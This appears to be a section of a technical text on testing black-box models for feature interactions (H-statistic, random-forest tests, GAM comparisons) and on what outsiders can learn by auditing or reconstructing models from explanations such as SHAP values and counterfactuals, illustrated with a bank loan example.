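An analyst with many pairs of features to examine may want one number for each. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) proposed the H-statistic. Let $F_j$ be the average curve for feature $j$ and $F_{jk}$ the average surface for features $j$ and $k$, each shifted to average zero over the data. Then

$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_i\bigl[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-F_j(x_{ij})-F_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2},$$

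where $i$ runs over the people in the data. Apart from a constant, the expression in square brackets is the interventional pair term. $H^2$ thus compares the size of the interaction with the size of the pair's whole joint effect.

In the earlier model that adds 80 points for having both a permanent job and no debts, the two main effects and the interaction all have size 20, so $H^2=\tfrac13$. If the model also added 360 points for a permanent job, that feature's main effect would have size 200 and $H^2$ would fall to about 0.01, even though the interaction would still move everyone's score by 20 points.

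Gao and Sun criticise the statistic for this dependence on main effects, which can also make a tiny interaction look large if the pair has almost no other effect. When they ranked pairs by the numerator alone, the top 15 included 88% of the true interactions, up from 48%.

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a failure of this kind. The data came from a formula with an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but in a boosted model the H-statistic was highest for two pairs of features that the formula didn't use at all.

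It is also hard to say what counts as a high value of the statistic. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that it can exceed 1, that nobody has set thresholds for weak or strong interactions, and that estimates from a subsample can be unstable. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) adds that the statistic relies on predictions for unrealistic combinations of features.

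These problems matter less for refuting additivity. As with pair terms estimated from a shared sample, any value above rounding error proves that the model has an interaction. Zero for every pair is weaker evidence of additivity, because averaging can hide interactions among three or more features. In the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, with independent zero-mean features, $H_{12}$ is zero, but a four-point check on $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $x_3=1$ finds the interaction. Friedman and Popescu also define a three-way version and one that compares a single feature with all the others together, either of which would detect this interaction.

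### The fitted model and the process behind the data

The boosted model that appeared to have the wrong interactions may in fact have had them. According to Gao and Sun, a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none, because it also fits noise. The H-statistic can therefore correctly measure a model's interactions and still be misleading about the process that generated its training data.

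Conversely, a GAM trained on data with strong interactions is still additive. The applicant is asking about the bank's model, so an interaction that came from noise counts as much as any other. A scientist who uses a model to study nature needs to know whether the interaction would reappear in new data.

Friedman and Popescu compare the H-statistic with its values on artificial data. They fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to make new outcomes, and train the full model on these. Any interaction in the new model must come from noise or from correlated features. They repeat this many times to see whether the original value is unusually high.

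Goldstein and colleagues use the same idea for a visual test. They hide the real ICE plot among 19 plots from artificial additive data and ask a viewer to find the odd one out. If the data are additive, the viewer has a one-in-20 chance of picking the real plot. In the depression data, the real plot was easy to identify. In a white wine dataset, the evidence that acidity interacts with other features was much weaker.

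Mentch and Hooker (2016), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, developed a test that doesn't need artificial data. They assume that the outcome is an unknown function $F$ plus noise, and train a random forest in which each tree is trained on a small subsample of the data. With enough data, the forest's predictions approximately follow a normal distribution, and they estimate its covariance from the variation between trees.

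For two features, the test uses a grid of $N_1$ values of one and $N_2$ values of the other. The null hypothesis is that $F(x_1,x_2)=F_1(x_1)+F_2(x_2)$ at every grid point. From the forest's predictions $\hat F_{ij}$, the test computes the residuals

$$r_{ij}=\hat F_{ij}-\hat F_{i\cdot}-\hat F_{\cdot j}+\hat F_{\cdot\cdot},$$

where a dot means an average over that index. Each residual is an average of four-point checks with one corner at $(i,j)$. The test statistic combines them into one number,

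$$T=r^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-}r,$$

where $\hat\Sigma^{-}$ is a generalised inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. Under the null hypothesis, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(N_1-1)(N_2-1)$ degrees of freedom. For a four-by-four grid, the test rejects additivity at the 5% level if $T$ is above 16.92.

Mentch and Hooker simulated outcomes from $X_1+X_2+\beta X_1X_2$ plus a little noise, with 1,000 datasets for $\beta=0$ and 1,000 for $\beta=1$. They compared their test with the standard test for an interaction in a linear regression, which has an advantage here because it assumes the correct formula.

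| Training examples | Forest: false rejections | Forest: interactions detected | Regression: false rejections | Regression: interactions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.5% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 500 | 4.7% | 99.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 99.9% | 4.6% | 100% |

When $\beta=0$, the test usually didn't reject additivity, although the forest itself almost certainly had interactions. A four-point check on the forest would have found them.

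With more noise, the test often misses real interactions. For the product $x_1x_2$ and 500 training examples, it detected the interaction every time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 70.2% of the time at 0.25 and 8.5% at 0.5. A finer grid, with the residuals compressed into a few random combinations, raised the last two figures to 92.7% and 30.5%. So failing to reject additivity is not good evidence that the process is additive.

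In data on changes in wood thrush populations, the test found an interaction between a group of three pollution features and a group containing elevation and abundance. The statistic was 52.30, far above the critical value of 16.92.

Gao and Sun's own method needs only two trained models, whatever the number of features. It trains them on separate halves of the training data and measures how much of each interaction in the first model the second reproduces. For French motor insurance claims, the second model reproduced 78% of the strongest interaction, between a vehicle's age and its brand, but only 3% of the fifth strongest, between the vehicle's age and the region. Both interactions were real properties of the first model, but only the one between age and brand is likely to reflect a stable pattern in the data.

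### Training an additive model for comparison

Another way to look for interactions is to see how well a model performs without them. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) describes an early method, Additive Groves, which trains models with and without one interaction and compares their performance. This is slow because each interaction requires more training. Enouen and Liu propose removing all the interactions at once by training a GAM on the same task and seeing whether it matches the black box. They use this to check whether SHAP explanations of the black box are trustworthy.

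They tried this on hourly bicycle rentals, the dominant tree species in parts of a Colorado forest, and photographs of birds. The first row of the table shows the bicycle error, so lower is better, and the other rows show accuracy. The paper labels the error $R^2$, which usually means the share of variance a model explains.

| Task | Neural network | GAM of order 1 | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
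| Bicycle rentals, error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family, accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

For bicycles, the GAM with interactions used 20 groups of up to three features. The hour and whether it is a working day have an important interaction, since people ride at different times at weekends. Herbinger and colleagues found the same interaction in ICE curves, though it was not visible in the average curve. For trees, the GAM used 50 groups of up to five features. Altitude and soil type are correlated in this data and partly carry the same information about the species.

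For the bird images, a GAM of order 1 adds up separate contributions from small patches of the picture. The best GAM with interactions could combine patches in three-by-three blocks, but it was far less accurate than the network. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that the network may use interactions over longer distances or among more patches, or that a better design or training method might improve the GAM.

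A gap in accuracy is evidence against additivity because an additive network would itself be a GAM. If the bicycle network were additive, some GAM would have an error of 6.59%, but the trained GAM had an error of 17.4%. So either the network has interactions or the GAM was trained badly. Interactions are much more likely, since adding a few of them to the GAM removed the gap.

A black box can be as accurate as a GAM without being additive. Suppose the true outcome is an additive score plus an interaction that adds 10 points for half the population and subtracts 10 for the rest. A GAM that ignores the interaction is off by 10 points for everyone. A black box that doubles the interaction to 20 points is also off by 10 for everyone. The two models are equally accurate, but their predictions differ by 20 points for everyone.

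Training the GAM on the black box's predictions, as Enouen and Liu also suggest, is more informative than training it on the true outcomes. If the GAM then stays within 2 points of the black box on new inputs, the black box is within 2 points of an additive function on those inputs. This holds however the GAM was trained. A poor match is less conclusive because a better GAM might exist, but four-point checks can limit how much better it could be. With independent features, the distance from the black box to the closest additive model is at least half the root mean square of $D$ and at most the GAM's own mismatch.

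The result also depends on which inputs are tested. In the earlier population, where permanent jobs and freedom from debt always occur together, a GAM trained on predictions for real people would perfectly match the model that adds 80 points only to people with both. A four-point check would find the interaction, because it also queries the model about someone with a permanent job and debts.

### What each test needs and what it can establish

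The table compares these tests with inferences from interventional explanations. It assumes exact values and an output with no upper or lower limit.

| Evidence | Access needed | If it indicates an interaction | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SHAP list | one explanation | it can't do so by itself | no conclusion |
| SHAP values of people who share a feature value | several explanations with the same background data | the model is not additive | interactions may cancel or lie elsewhere |
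| Pair term | one explanation with interactions | the model is not additive | interactions may cancel or lie elsewhere |
| Four-point checks | four predictions each, at chosen inputs | the model is not additive | if the checks are random, violations are probably rare |
| ICE plot | predictions along a curve for each person | the model is not additive | no sign of an interaction with that feature at the plotted points |
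| H-statistic for a pair | many predictions and a sample of data | the model is not additive | interactions may disappear in the averages |
| Random-forest test | training data and control over the forest's training | the process behind the data probably has an interaction | the test may have missed one |
| GAM with lower or equal accuracy | training data and the black box's accuracy | the black box probably has interactions, if the GAM is well trained | a GAM can predict the outcome equally well, but the black box may still have interactions |
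| GAM trained on predictions | many predictions | the black box probably has interactions, if the GAM is well trained | the black box is close to additive on the tested inputs |

An applicant with one score and one list can't run any of the prediction-based tests, but the bank can, and it has often made the necessary predictions already. With ten features and 100 background rows, computing one exact SHAP list takes 102,400 model runs, which include the corners of 25,600 rectangles for every pair of features. The applicant receives only ten averages from these runs, while the bank could check each rectangle, and a non-zero $D$ in any one would prove that the model is not additive.

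## Auditing and model reconstruction from many explanations

Applicants who can't query the bank's model could pool the decisions and explanations they have received, or a regulator could collect them. Researchers have studied what such an outsider can learn. The literature on auditing covers whether the explanations match the model, and a separate literature on reconstruction covers whether someone could use them to copy it. In most of these studies, the outsider knows the model class from the start.

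### Checking that explanations match the model

A company controls both its model and the software that explains it, so it can influence which explanations people receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how much data an outsider needs to check those explanations. Their auditor sees the model's yes/no decision and the explanation for each person in a random sample.

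Here, an explanation means a region around the applicant plus a simple classifier that should imitate the model there. An anchor has this form because it gives everyone covered by its rule the same decision. A gradient also fits if we read it as a linear classifier on a small ball around the applicant. SHAP doesn't fit because its values don't refer to any region.

Suppose an anchor covers 5% of applicants and has a stated precision of 97%. In a random sample of 10,000 applicants, it would cover about 500, so the auditor should find about 15 exceptions. Finding 60 would be strong evidence that the stated precision is wrong. But if the anchor covers one applicant in a million, the sample probably contains nobody else to check it on.

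The auditor's task is to estimate how many people have explanations with an error rate above some threshold $\gamma$. The difficulty depends mainly on the locality $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for almost any data distribution and any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample is smaller than about

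$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also give a method that always succeeds with high probability if the sample size is around

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2},$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance on the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the share of people. For small tolerances, both bounds grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so regions half as large need about twice as much data.

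An auditor cannot rely on combining weak evidence from many regions that each contain only two or three people. The proof of the lower bound uses models for which a few people from one region give no information about the accuracy of that region's explanation.

The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, a linear explanation on a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. The table shows how many random people an auditor would need to sample, on average, to find one inside the largest ball with an error rate below a sixth.

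| Features | People needed to find one in the ball |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 9 |
| 5 | at least 81 |
| 10 | at least 19,683 |
| 20 | at least 1.16 billion |

With 22 features, the number exceeds the world's population. Real loan data don't lie on spheres, however, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to be auditable on tables with few features, because the anchor method looks for rules that cover many people. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) studies how to learn the average label around each point. Its results apply directly to auditing anchors and support the finding that very small regions require large samples.

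This kind of audit doesn't require a particular model class or reveal which one was used. A points table and a forest of deep trees both pass if their explanations are accurate. An outsider could at least check that each list of SHAP values adds up to the score minus the average score, but a bank could pass that check with invented lists that divide the difference equally among the features.

### Auditing with chosen inputs

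An auditor who can choose the inputs needs far less data. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider whether a feature such as a postcode can ever change a model's decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the postcode. As with random four-point checks, if the decision differs in at least 1% of all such pairs, testing a few hundred will probably reveal a difference, whatever the model class.

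If the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, one provably nearest counterfactual is enough to show whether it uses the postcode. The change from the applicant to the counterfactual is proportional to the model's weights, so the postcode has a weight of zero exactly when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For a non-linear model, an unchanged postcode would show only that the smallest change that alters the decision doesn't involve the postcode.

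In the worst case, anchors may not reduce the number of queries at all, though typical anchors reduced it considerably in the experiments. When each decision from a decision tree is explained by the path that led to it, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree.

Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy for any finite list of candidate models. The auditor repeatedly chooses the query that will eliminate the most candidates, and stops when the remaining ones either all have the property being audited or all lack it. If the list contained both additive and non-additive models, and queries returned scores, the auditor could use this strategy to determine whether the bank's model is additive. The auditor would need to be sure that the bank's model is on the list.

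### Reconstructing linear models and small networks

Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for copying a model through its outputs. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) survey 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. They conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe. Gradients can be almost as revealing as the model's parameters, counterfactuals reveal where decisions change, and lists of important features can suggest what to query next.

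A single gradient gives all the weights of a linear model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. Under certain independence conditions, a network of $h$ units can be recovered from about $h\log h$ gradients at chosen inputs, regardless of the number of features. With labels alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $h$ times the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 100 units and 1,000 features requires roughly 460 gradients, compared with 100,000 labels.

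In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, a copy of the model reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 when using label queries. A copy with that accuracy may still differ from the original on some inputs.

A network with one hidden layer may or may not be additive. For example, it is additive if each hidden unit uses only one feature. Recovering the full network would therefore answer the applicant's question, but only for someone who already knew that the model was a network with one hidden layer.

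Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that the number of counterfactuals needed to reconstruct a linear classifier depends on how the explanation measures distance. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000, and the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance has an income of £34,000 and debts of £8,000. If the lender's rule is linear, the line between these two points meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so the lender must accept applicants when twice their income exceeds their debts by at least £60,000.

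If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual for the same lender is an income of £35,000 with the same debts. That counterfactual also fits a lender who ignores debts and requires an income of £35,000, so one counterfactual is no longer enough to identify the lender's rule. The table gives Otto and colleagues' query counts for $p$ features. A robust counterfactual still works after any small change up to a known size.

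| Explanation and distance | Queries | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| nearest counterfactual, straight-line | 1 | 1 |
| nearest counterfactual, sum of changes | $p+1$ | 11 |
| robust counterfactual, straight-line | 1, plus 1 decision | 2 |
| robust counterfactual, sum of changes | $p+1$, plus $p+1$ decisions | 22 |

These counts assume exact answers and features that can take any real value. The number in the second row can rise to $2p-1$ if the first inputs lie on the boundary. The queries recover the boundary but not the scores on either side of it, because a lender could double every weight and the cutoff without changing any decision.

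If a model is linear, some of its decisions can reveal others, even if nobody chose the known decisions strategically. For example, if a lender using such a model refuses someone who earns £30,000 and accepts an otherwise identical person who earns £45,000, it must also refuse an otherwise identical person who earns £20,000. Otto and colleagues give an efficient way to find every decision that a given collection implies.

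The same calculation produces a linear boundary even when the model is a forest. A second counterfactual off this boundary would reveal the mistake, but one on it wouldn't prove that the model is linear.

### Recovering trees and forests exactly

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover the decisions of trees and random forests exactly. They assume a service that lets them choose an input and a box of inputs, then returns the nearest counterfactual inside the box. If the service reports that there isn't one, every input in the box gets the same decision. The method divides the input space into smaller and smaller boxes until each box has a single decision.

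If feature $i$ has $s_i$ different split values, their worst-case count simplifies to

$$2\prod_i (s_i+1)-1$$

queries. For three features with nine split values each, that is 1,999 queries. Their benchmark for an ideal strategy that knows the model in advance and only has to verify it is 55. For ten such features, the worst case is almost 20 billion, and the benchmark is 181. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space can improve on this worst-case ratio.

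In experiments, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact method for decision trees. For forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, probably because large forests contain many redundant splits. The forest experiments used only one dataset, with five features, all yes/no answers or ordered categories. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that real services rarely search for the nearest counterfactual inside a box the user chooses.

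The query bound assumes that the model's boundaries run parallel to the feature axes, as in a tree. If the service is truthful and the method finishes, the result confirms that assumption, because the service has reported a single decision throughout each box. If the model had a linear boundary that depended on both income and debts, the method would never finish, because some boxes would always contain both decisions.

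The result still doesn't show how the bank trained its model, since the method returns one tree even if the original was a forest. It also may not show whether the score is additive. Suppose one model gives everyone 600 points and adds 40 for a permanent job and 40 for having no debts, while another also starts at 600 but adds 80 only for people with both advantages. With a cutoff of 660, both models approve only people with both, so an exact copy of the decisions can't distinguish the points table from the model with an interaction. The copy can rule out a points table only if the decisions form a pattern that no additive score allows, such as approving only people with exactly one of the two advantages.

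### Why recovery is compatible with the impossibility theorems

Khouna and colleagues recover trees of any depth exactly. This is possible because a provably nearest counterfactual shows that every point closer to the input gets the same decision as the input, and a report that a box contains no counterfactual shows the same for every point in the box. Günther and colleagues proved that, for trees of any depth, any finite number of SHAP lists or ordinary counterfactuals at random inputs cannot rule out any predictions for a new random sample.

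Someone who chooses the inputs can cover the whole space. The nearest counterfactuals for a finite number of random applicants would still determine many decisions, but a deep tree could have more splits in the gaps between the regions those counterfactuals cover.

For linear models, the class does most of the work, so one gradient or one straight-line counterfactual is enough even at a random input.

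With SHAP, choosing the inputs isn't enough to reconstruct a model whose trees can have any depth, because any finite number of lists can miss some interactions. It can be enough if the model is known to be additive. For example, recovering a points table with ten features and ten possible values for each takes 91 scores if only scores are available, one for the constant and nine for each feature. With interventional SHAP, ten well-chosen lists and their scores are enough, because each list gives one point on each of the ten features' curves.

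But the same ten lists would also produce a points table that matched the scores of all ten inputs if the bank's model had interactions. Someone who knew how common each value was could check whether each recovered curve averaged to zero, as it must for an additive model. If any curve did not, the model could not be additive, but a model with interactions could also pass this check.

### How much explanations add to predictions

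To measure what an explanation contributes, Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attack with and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{success with predictions and explanations}-\text{success with predictions alone}.$$

To isolate the effect of the explanations, a study should keep everything else the same, including the number of queries and the attacker's own data. Many studies change several of these at once, so their results don't isolate that effect. The survey also recommends that researchers state whether they count requests or model runs, since one SHAP or LIME request can involve many runs.

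Magara and colleagues made this comparison for an existing extraction method, using six tabular datasets and five kinds of model. They measured how often the copied model agreed with the original on new cases. The method uses explanations to choose which features to change in its next query. With LIME, it also uses the edges of the applicant's bins to decide which values to try.

| What changed | Average effect on agreement, in percentage points |
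|---|---|
| features ranked by SHAP instead of chosen at random | −0.16 |
| features ranked by LIME instead of chosen at random | −0.64 |
| LIME's bin edges instead of steps from the current value | +6.66 |
| the service's bin edges instead of the outsider's own | −0.71 |

The rankings gave no reliable advantage. The bin edges helped by up to 41 points, but by default LIME places them at the quartiles of its background data, so they contain no information about the model. In the 12 combinations of dataset and model where bin edges had clearly helped (last row), outsiders who calculated the edges from their own data did just as well. The service's edges had a clear advantage, 5.4 points on average, only when the outsider's data lacked most of the classes the model could predict.

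These results concern one way of using SHAP and LIME. The method uses the order of the SHAP values but discards their signs and sizes, which make it possible to recover a points table from ten lists. The study also didn't test gradients or counterfactuals.

Magara and colleagues assumed that an attacker can identify the original model's family, so they trained each copy in that family. Khouna and colleagues found that knowing the family helps when training copies on counterfactuals, but knowing the original's exact settings doesn't. An outsider who doesn't know the family could train copies from several families and see which agrees best with the original, but this method usually picked the wrong family in the earlier experiment with 11 families.

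A copy that closely matches the original model also isn't good evidence of the original's class. In one study in the survey, copies trained on counterfactuals agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in an income dataset after 1,000 queries. The survey warns that a copy can agree with the original on most ordinary cases and still miss whole branches of a tree, and an interaction could lie in one of them. It compares the 13 extraction studies on measures such as agreement, accuracy and number of queries, but none of the studies measured how often an attacker could identify the model class.
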